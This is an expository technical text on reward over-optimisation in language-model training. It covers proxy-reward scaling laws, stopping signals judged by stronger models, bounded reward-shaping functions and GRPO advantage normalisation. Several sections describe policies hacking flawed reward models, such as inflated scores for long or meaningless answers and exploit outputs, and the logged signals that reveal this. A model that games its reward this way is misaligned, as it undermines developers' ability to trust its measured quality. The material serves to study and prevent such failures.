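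Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They selected responses by best-of-n or by reweighting the samples with the exponential formula for π*. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

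A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, the line explained 95% to 96%. The alternatives compared as follows for the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n.

| Peak gain grows in line with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
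| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

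The theory makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about similar answers, whereas real reward models rely on generalising between them. The choice of pairs to compare must not depend on their rewards, which rules out collecting new comparisons on a policy's best outputs. The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems to matter less, since the fits held even though gold rewards were visibly skewed on the four prompts the team inspected. No one has yet tested the law with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

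The theory also explains why the gold reward stops rising better than why it declines. Its ideal proxy gives each response the average gold reward implied by the comparisons. Optimising that proxy too hard wastes effort but never lowers the expected gold reward. A real network gives confident scores to unfamiliar text, which can make the gold reward fall instead of levelling off.

### When full optimisation is worse than none

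Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a closely related selection model and reach a much darker result. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and picks whatever leads to the outcome with the highest proxy reward. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to stay acceptable. Their lower bound is

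information ≥ (1/q) · KL(v ‖ w)

Here v is the lowest acceptable value and w is close to the value reached by fully optimising an arbitrary reward. The KL divergence is between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities v and w. The number q is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and q = one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the proxy would require at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement for a capable coding agent is vastly larger, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

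The two models differ on the danger because they assume different starting points. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an arbitrary suitable response is as good on average as the starting policy's choice, so a useless proxy does no harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome is far worse than what happens when the agent knows nothing and achieves little. Best-of-n with a moderate n resembles the first case, since every candidate is something the reference model would plausibly write. Long reinforcement learning can move closer to the second. As in the other model, though, Marklund and colleagues' bound assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, so better generalisation could lower the requirement.

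Their model also supports a limited budget. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy carrying that much information, combined with some strength of KL penalty, beats the uninformed baseline, provided that the baseline policies are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It does not provide a way to find the right penalty strength.

### What to log in a run without a gold reward

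In a real run, developers have to locate the peak by measuring during training. The easiest way to get a second score is to use data they already have. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy against one model and monitored it with the other. According to Lambert, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. If the logarithmic law holds, halving the data lowers the limit on the gain only slightly, by about 5% in the example with 100,000 comparisons. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the policy has improved.

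A stronger judge from a different model family gives a more independent check. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. Every 20 steps, they graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark with both the training judge and a judge that cost 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

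They track four quantities: the stronger judge's score, the gap between the judges, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts, and the reward on the training task. The size of the gap means little, because one judge may be stricter. The warning sign is the stronger judge's score falling while the training judge's score rises, which a constant difference in strictness cannot produce. A judge whose errors change with the policy's style could produce the same pattern, so someone should read samples from before and after the apparent peak in the stronger judge's score.

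The training reward can be useless as a stopping signal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge with a panel of three frontier models. Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising to about the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. They recommend taking the criteria that the policy has newly satisfied since the previous check and measuring the share that all three panel models reject. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

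Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is the difference between those answers' average log-probability per token with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. The signal's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. They ran each configuration only once, so the method needs more testing before anyone relies on it alone.

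A better judge cannot fix a poor rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer and less accurate. The log should therefore include some comparisons in which judges, ideally people, see only the prompt and the two answers.

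A small labelling budget is better spent on comparing the current policy's highest-scoring outputs than on comparing a random sample. A reward model can agree with people on 80% of ordinary pairs and still rank the best answers almost at random. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), argues that the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses is what counts, because those are the responses a well-trained policy produces.

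The log should also record the KL divergence from the reference model at every evaluation. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows at a roughly constant rate and regularly spaced checkpoints cover the curve well. A low total does not prove that the policy is safe, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a policy can adopt a trick such as a flattering tone with hardly any effect on the overall divergence. They also warn that any measurement used as a penalty or a stopping rule comes under optimisation pressure. The judge that picks the final checkpoint should therefore not be part of the reward, and its choice should be confirmed on a different set of prompts.

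## Bounding the reward: ceilings, clipping and saturating curves

The gold reward falls when the policy finds outputs that get high proxy rewards for the wrong reasons. Developers can respond by reducing very high scores. They leave the reward model unchanged and apply a function to its score r before the policy trains on it, which researchers call reward shaping.

### Five shaping functions

A fixed ceiling replaces every score above a limit c with c. A running clip limits scores at both ends, typically to within one standard deviation s of the mean μ of the scores seen so far, so its limits move as the policy changes. Engineers had already used reward clipping to train agents to play Atari games. Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, which puts every reward between 0 and 1. Lambert mentions rescaling to this interval among the implementation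 choices that can make learning more stable.

The other two functions compare the score with r_ref, the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. One is the centred sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), which under the Bradley–Terry formula is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore call this method Preference As Reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. The other function is the logarithm of that probability.

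| Function | Formula | Slope at low scores | Slope at high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, c) | 1 | 0 above c |
| Running clip | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | 0 below μ − s | 0 above μ + s |
| Min-max | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 1 / (r_max − r_min) | 1 / (r_max − r_min) |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

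The slope is the extra reward for one more point of score. The centred sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at the reference score and only 0.018 four points above or below it. The log-sigmoid's slope is 0.98 four points below the reference score, 0.5 at it and 0.018 four points above. Both functions give little extra reward for improving an answer that already scores very well, but only the log-sigmoid still gives a large reward for improving a very bad one.

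Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from the goal of making the trained model behave like the starting model restricted to good answers. An answer counts as good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, each answer's new probability should then be proportional to its old probability times its chance of being good. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the old probability by exp(reward/β), so at β = 1 the reward has to be the logarithm of that chance.

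If two answers beat the reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, training on raw scores at β = 1 shifts the odds towards the second answer by a factor of 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. The log-sigmoid and the centred sigmoid both shift the odds by a factor of only 1.01. The two functions differ for bad answers. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the log-sigmoid favours the better answer by a factor of 10, and the centred sigmoid by a factor of 1.01.

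### What a bound guarantees

None of the five functions reverses the order of two answers to a prompt, although a ceiling or a clip can make them tie. If an exploit has the highest raw score, no other output scores higher after shaping. Best-of-n picks the same answer with the centred sigmoid as with raw scores, and a policy trained without a KL penalty still maximises its expected reward by putting all its probability on the exploit.

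With a KL penalty, a bound limits how much the exploit can gain. Suppose the total reward for an output lies between 0 and 1. In the best policy's factor exp(r/β)/Z, the numerator is then at most exp(1/β). Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is at least 1 because no reward is negative, so

π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

At β = 1, no output can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was. The limit rises to about 22,000 times at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, which is too high to matter in practice. Taking logarithms shows that the KL divergence of the best policy cannot exceed 1/β nats, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. If the rewards span a range R instead of 1, the limit on the likelihood ratio becomes exp(R/β). A fixed ceiling and the log-sigmoid put no lower limit on the reward, so neither provides this guarantee.

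The same ratio also affects how reliable the reward model is. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) averages the ratio over a policy's outputs to measure how well data from the reference model cover that policy. The higher the average, the more comparisons a learner needs to make accurate estimates for that policy. A bounded reward caps the average at exp(1/β), but at β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, which still allows very poor coverage.

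The guarantee also requires the bound to apply to the total reward for the whole output. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. If the trained policy chooses the rewarded action with probability p, it is (2p)^N times as likely as the reference policy to choose that action N times in a row. At β = 1, p is 0.73, so the ratio is about 45 after 10 steps and about 180 million after 50.

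Replacing the reference model with the current policy during training also loosens the limit. If the reward stays the same, k rounds of training, each with a new reference model, have the same best policy as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore allow a factor of 22,000. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that such resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate, so a looser limit does not always produce a worse result.

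### An example with three outputs

Suppose the reference model has three possible outputs. A poor answer scores 1 and a good answer scores 2, and each has probability 0.49. The third output has probability 0.02 and scores 12 because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. With r_ref set to 1.5, the centred sigmoid turns the scores into 0.38, 0.62 and 1.00. The table shows the probabilities under the best policy.

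| Reward | Good answer, β = 1 | Exploit, β = 1 | Good answer, β = 0.1 | Exploit, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 99.8% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Centred sigmoid | 54.3% | 3.2% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 59.8% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 82.3% |
| Min-max | 49.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Ceiling at 5 | 45.7% | 37.5% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Ceiling at 2 | 71.0% | 2.9% | 96.1% | 3.9% |

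At β = 1, the centred sigmoid holds the exploit at 3.2%, but the good answer rises only from 49% to 54% because the bound limits every output's gain, including gains the designers want. At β = 0.1, the exploit reaches 62%. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also warns that training on wrong scores can amplify the error.

Only the ceiling at 2 does well in both columns, because it gives the exploit the same reward as the good answer. But choosing it requires knowing what a good answer scores. A ceiling of 5 fails at β = 0.1, even though it is well below the exploit's score of 12. In this example, the position of the bound matters more than the shape of the curve.

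The reference model's scores can also set the bound. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. The quantile lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the answers in the same order. In the example, the poor answer gets 0.49, the good answer 0.98 and the exploit 1.00. At β = 0.1, the best policy under this reward gives the good answer 94.6% of the time and the exploit 4.7% of the time.

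The quantile also comes with a much tighter limit. When ties are rare, quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, so Z equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The largest possible gain is then

1 / (β(1 − exp(−1/β)))

This is about 1/β when β is small, so at β = 0.1 no output can become more than about 10 times as likely, compared with 22,000 times for an arbitrary reward in the same range. The drawback is that the quantile doesn't measure how much better an answer is than everything the reference model writes. With 64 sampled reference answers, an answer slightly better than the best of them and one far better both score 1.

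### Shaping methods compared on a small model

Fu and colleagues compared shaping methods on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons, then trained it with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. Their reward model was about 70% accurate on held-out comparisons. They used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the final policies with the fine-tuned model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and the fine-tuned model scores 50% by definition.

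| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The raw-score policies produced text that earned high rewards without being useful. One policy, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described beaches and resort amenities at length instead. Another answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and celestial phrases.

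The table exaggerates the advantage of shaping because it compares policies at the end of the run. When Fu and colleagues used each run's best checkpoint, the win rate was 70.5% with raw scores, 70.6% with the running clip, 72.2% with the log-sigmoid and 69.4% with the centred sigmoid. They conclude that the centred sigmoid does not improve peak performance. It gives developers more time to stop before performance falls, which helps when they can check only occasionally. In the second of two passes through the prompts, the win rate fell with min-max but remained high with the centred sigmoid.

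In the one-pass runs, win rates began to fall when the raw score reached about 6 under the raw-score, running-clip, mean-and-standard-deviation and log-sigmoid methods. With min-max and the centred sigmoid, scores never exceeded that level. The team also trained for two passes with fixed ceilings, including one at 5. Lower ceilings reduced over-optimisation, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. These results are direct evidence that very high scores cause win rates to fall, at least for this reward model.

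An uncentred sigmoid, σ(r), did much worse than one centred on the score of a single reference answer per prompt. Using ten reference answers brought no clear further gain. Centring matters because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If ordinary answers happen to score around 5, the uncentred sigmoid has a slope of only 0.007 there, and the policy learns very little. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid that stayed almost flat until the score was well above the reference answer's. It led to lower win rates early on and over-optimisation later.

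Wang and colleagues found the same for the log-sigmoid, which gave worse results than raw scores when applied without centring. Centring alone had no effect, as the formula for the best policy predicts, because subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out in Z.

Their results for the full log-sigmoid were better than the 47.6% in the table. They trained small PaLM 2 models for 20,000 steps at several penalty strengths and compared the results at similar KL divergences. The log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every divergence, according to two separate judge models. The trained policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored highly. The two studies are compatible, because the log-sigmoid can improve the trade-off at a given divergence without preventing a decline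 in a longer run. It had the highest win rate of any method when Fu and colleagues took the best checkpoint.

The decline may be due to the choice of reference score. For the log-sigmoid, both teams set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores (Wang and colleagues did so for helpfulness), whereas the centred sigmoid used the scores of ordinary sampled answers. A higher reference score makes the curve flatten later. When Wang and colleagues added the log-sigmoids of several rewards together, they found lower reference scores more suitable.

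Two theorems by Fu and colleagues offer limited further support for the centred sigmoid. The first bounds the variance of the discounted return by 1/(1 − γ)² when each reward lies between −1 and 1. At the usual RLHF setting of γ = 1, this bound is infinite. The second shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy-gradient estimate among rewards that equal the sigmoid on average. For example, using a preference probability of 0.8 is less noisy than drawing a random win or loss with that probability. The theorem does not show that the sigmoid is better than a ceiling or min-max, because their average rewards differ from the sigmoid.

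### A plateau as a stopping signal

The value of the centred sigmoid can also help an engineer decide when to stop training. Fu and colleagues compared it with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first but diverged once the sigmoid exceeded about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer. A bounded reward has to level off as it approaches its maximum, while a raw score might keep rising well past that point. An engineer can therefore treat a plateau in the bounded reward, or an average near 0.8, as a reason to pause training and run an independent evaluation.

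A plateau does not prove that the policy is at its best, since quality may have peaked earlier. The 0.8 threshold also comes from one set of small reward models and one judge, so a developer with a different reward model would need to find a new threshold.

### Why a running clip may fail where a fixed ceiling helps

The running clip and the fixed ceiling both cut off high scores, but only the ceiling reduced over-optimisation. The experiments do not establish why, but it may be because the clip's upper limit depends on the scores of the policy's own outputs. As the policy finds more outputs with inflated scores, the mean and spread of those scores rise, and the limit rises with them.

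In the three-output example, the reference model's scores have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the upper limit is 3.3. At β = 1, the best policy under this clip produces the exploit 9.5% of the time. Recomputing the limits from that policy's outputs raises the upper limit to 5.8 and the exploit's share to 56%. After a second recomputation, the upper limit is 12.6, so the exploit receives its full raw score. The lower limit is now 2.4, above both ordinary scores, so the good and poor answers receive the same reward.

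This calculation jumps straight to the best policy after each change of limits. Continuing it would narrow the band around 12 and make the policy swing back. A real run moves in small steps and averages over past scores, so the figures illustrate the feedback loop but can't be used to predict how a run would end.

Earlier experiments also suggest that a moving band is unreliable by itself. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. They subtracted the running mean from each reward, divided by the running standard deviation, and clipped the result at ±δ. A tight clip of δ = 0.3 looked stable for a while, but the reward, KL divergence and other measures kept rising together, which the team took as a sign that a longer run would collapse. Looser clips produced higher final rewards, but these did not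 mean better answers in human evaluation. The team recommends combining a loose clip with a KL penalty. Training with both, along with several other measures, remained stable for 10,000 steps. The penalty may have helped because its reference model stays fixed while the band moves.

Min-max scaling doesn't fit this interpretation neatly, because its limits also move and it still worked for one pass. However, its output always stays between 0 and 1, and each new extreme score widens the range and lowers the slope for every answer. If scores range from −4 to 6, min-max divides them by 10, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 10. Some of its success may come from this stronger KL penalty. Its slope never flattens at high scores, which might explain the decline in the second pass.

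The centred sigmoid has a similar hidden effect. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so it makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to small differences in score. Wang and colleagues likewise needed smaller penalty coefficients with the log-sigmoid to reach the same KL divergence. Comparisons of shaping methods should therefore match the divergence, as theirs did, instead of using the same coefficient or number of steps for every method.

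### Results on other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues later compared raw scores with the centred sigmoid on four base models, using human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained with three reward-based algorithms, PPO, A2C and GRPO. A2C uses a critic but lacks PPO's limit on each update, and GRPO replaces the critic with normalised scores from a group of answers. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward, as another baseline.

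| Model and algorithm | Raw score | Centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, A2C | Win rate fell to 40% | About 74% |
| Gemma2-9B, A2C | Fell from about 50% to 0% | No collapse, modest improvement |
| Llama3.1-8B, PPO | Over-optimisation, then reward collapse | Steady training |
| Llama3.1-8B, GRPO | Fell from about 68% to 52% | Ended near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | About 84% | About 81% |

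The largest benefits came in runs with a critic. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the raw score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. The raw score then dropped to about 1.7, so over-optimisation turned into a general breakdown. The centred sigmoid prevented both the over-optimisation and the breakdown. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards make the critic's predictions harder to learn, which leads to excessive policy updates.

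Shaping mattered less without a critic. With GRPO, both Gemma models were fairly stable under either reward. On Llama3.1-8B, the centred sigmoid slowed GRPO's decline but did not stop it, and DPO's win rate of about 74% beat GRPO's under either reward. A2C has a critic but did not need shaping on Llama3.1-8B, where it was stable with raw scores.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the centred sigmoid had little effect with PPO, and with GRPO it finished about 3 points below the raw-score run. Fu and colleagues guess that earlier training in reasoning had made this model less sensitive to shaping. The raw-score run also showed no lasting over-optimisation for the bound to prevent.

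## Normalising rewards and advantages

Normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of scores from each score, then divides the result by the set's standard deviation. The two operations usually appear in one formula but affect training differently.

The mean score serves as a baseline when it is subtracted from each score. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each successful completion had an advantage of 2/3 over the mean of the other three. Subtracting the mean of all four gives 1/2 instead. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the second advantage is always (G − 1)/G times the first, where G is the number of completions. This makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

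Dividing every advantage by the same number also just changes the effective learning rate, but dividing each prompt's advantages by that prompt's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, performs both operations within each prompt. The policy writes G answers, a scorer gives each one a reward r_i, and the advantage is

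A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so GRPO needs no critic. (PopArt applies a similar normalisation to the targets that a critic learns from.)

Suppose seven of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the eighth earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.125/0.33 = 0.38, and the wrong one has −0.875/0.33 = −2.65.

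| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None in the group |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If k answers in a group of G are right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). The largest magnitude is √(G − 1), which occurs when exactly one answer is right or exactly one is wrong. It is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64.

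The same limit holds for any rewards. The advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1).

Multiplying every reward in a group by ten leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. In a group of eight, an exploit's advantage is at most 2.65, whether it scores 12 or 12,000. But the exploit also changes the other answers' advantages. If a group has four poor answers scoring 1 and three good ones scoring 2, the good answers each have an advantage of 1.15. If an eighth answer scores 12 by exploiting a flaw, its advantage is 2.62 and that of each good answer drops to −0.21, so training makes the good answers less likely.

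*STAR-GRPO* (2026) scores each answer in two ways and uses the pair of scores to estimate how reliable the reward is. It gives unreliable scores less weight in the group's baseline and makes smaller updates from groups whose scores are unreliable. In a test where the policy could exploit the way the scorer read its tokens, the method stopped the runaway growth of the exploited reward and improved a second score that did not share the flaw.

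### How division can undo saturation

Without division, advantages shrink as the differences between scores shrink, so the policy hardly changes if all the answers to a prompt score almost the same. Division removes this limit, because it gives scores of 4.00 and 4.01 the same advantages as scores of 4 and 5.

Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the compression from the saturating curves described earlier. Take two answers that score 4 and 5 points above the reference answer. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.993, a gap of 0.011. Subtracting the mean leaves about −0.006 and 0.006, and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and 1. Normalising the raw scores would give the same advantages.

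Normalising undoes less of the saturation when the group also contains a weaker answer. With scores of 0, 4 and 5, the gap between the top two advantages is 0.46 when the raw scores are normalised and 0.05 when they pass through the sigmoid first. Normalising after saturating therefore does the most damage when every answer in the group is already on the flat part of the curve, where saturation was supposed to stop the policy from optimising further.

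These calculated figures agree with Fu and colleagues' finding that the centred sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with a method that uses a critic. Fu and colleagues did not test whether division caused the difference, and GRPO's lack of a critic could also explain it.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generation. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small errors into full-sized advantages, and the policy over-optimises for them. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would partly offset the magnification. In the two-answer example, adding 0.01 would reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.36.

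### What GRPO maximises

For right-or-wrong rewards, division also changes the objective. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. In a large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average GRPO update is the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, GRPO therefore climbs

2 arcsin(√p)

averaged over prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches it from a study of rewards for solving a problem within several attempts.

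Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division by the standard deviation, so it maximises the plain success rate p. Raising p on a prompt by 10 percentage points adds 0.10 to that objective. Under the arcsine objective, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.20, while going from 1% to 11% adds 0.48.

Small groups weaken this effect. For groups of eight answers, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives a small improvement a weight of about 1.9 at a success rate of 50%, and the weight approaches 2.6 near 0% or 100%. In the large-group formula, the weight is 2 at 50% and grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

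Dividing by the standard deviation also speeds up collapse. For the policy with one long and one short answer, it changes the average push on the logit from 2αp(1 − p) to 2α√(p(1 − p)) in large groups. After 500 updates the logit reaches about 12.4 instead of 6.9, so the probability of the short answer is about four in a million instead of one in a thousand.

### Whether the extra weight is a defect

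*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias". In its experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than one trained with GRPO. But Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

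*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) says the opposite, that GRPO suppresses groups with extreme pass rates. Bay and Yearick's identity explains how both descriptions can be accurate. The update from a group with right-or-wrong rewards points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. Its strength equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards under GRPO and its square under Dr. GRPO.

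| Right answers out of 8 | Strength under GRPO | Strength under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Under GRPO, an evenly split group has 1.5 times as much influence as a 7–1 group, compared with 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO. GRPO thus gives extreme prompts less weight than balanced ones, but more than they would have if training maximised the success rate.

Bay and Yearick calculated how dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards affects training on 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. Assuming large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that had started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99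 with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, which does not. Each simulated problem had its own one-parameter policy, so learning one problem could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it might.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as a way to adapt the step size. It proves that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its objective curves, so prompts with low variance can safely take larger steps. The proof assumes a simple policy and one correct answer per question. The paper also tests division on school maths problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, division raised training accuracy after 300 iterations by about 3 points on the easier set and 7 points on the harder one, though the gaps later narrowed. Division made no clear difference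 for a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set that it had mostly solved already.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either objective. A flexible enough model would maximise both by answering every question correctly, so the choice mainly affects which prompts improve first. The extra weight is useful if the checker is reliable and hard problems matter most, but it is riskier with an unreliable checker, because one false pass among eight wrong answers receives the largest possible advantage.

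### Unanimous groups

When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. For a group of G answers, each correct with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On the 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. The share also changes as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that it rose from about 40% to 69% in a training run with Qwen2.5-7B, as accuracy levelled off.

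*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. Adding this filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42 to 50. The team added the filter after several other changes, so the gain may depend on those.

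*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for discarding most attempts at the hardest prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers in a DAPO group are wrong 85% of the time, and the filter drops the group. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more answers for hard prompts. The filter also prevents training from slowing down on its own, since updates would otherwise shrink as more prompts become fully solved.

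Keeping unanimous groups can harm training if the loss also contains a KL penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward produced no update, so the penalty controlled training, and the answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty.

### Biased advantages among mixed groups

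Looking only at mixed groups distorts the baseline. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight is about 18%, because groups with no right answer are excluded. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that right answers to hard prompts therefore get too small an advantage, and wrong answers to easy prompts too small a penalty. For the prompt solved 10% of the time, a right answer's advantage averages 0.79 instead of 0.90 before it is divided by the group's standard deviation.

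Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not remove the bias. At a success rate of 5%, a correct answer's advantage would be 4.36 in a very large group, but it cannot exceed 2.65 in a group of eight.

Yang and colleagues counteract the bias by strengthening the reward for right answers to hard prompts and the penalty for wrong answers to easy ones. With GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains may come from the new weighting itself, since the bias does not necessarily push training in the wrong direction. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute no update, so when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, leaving these groups out changes the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction.

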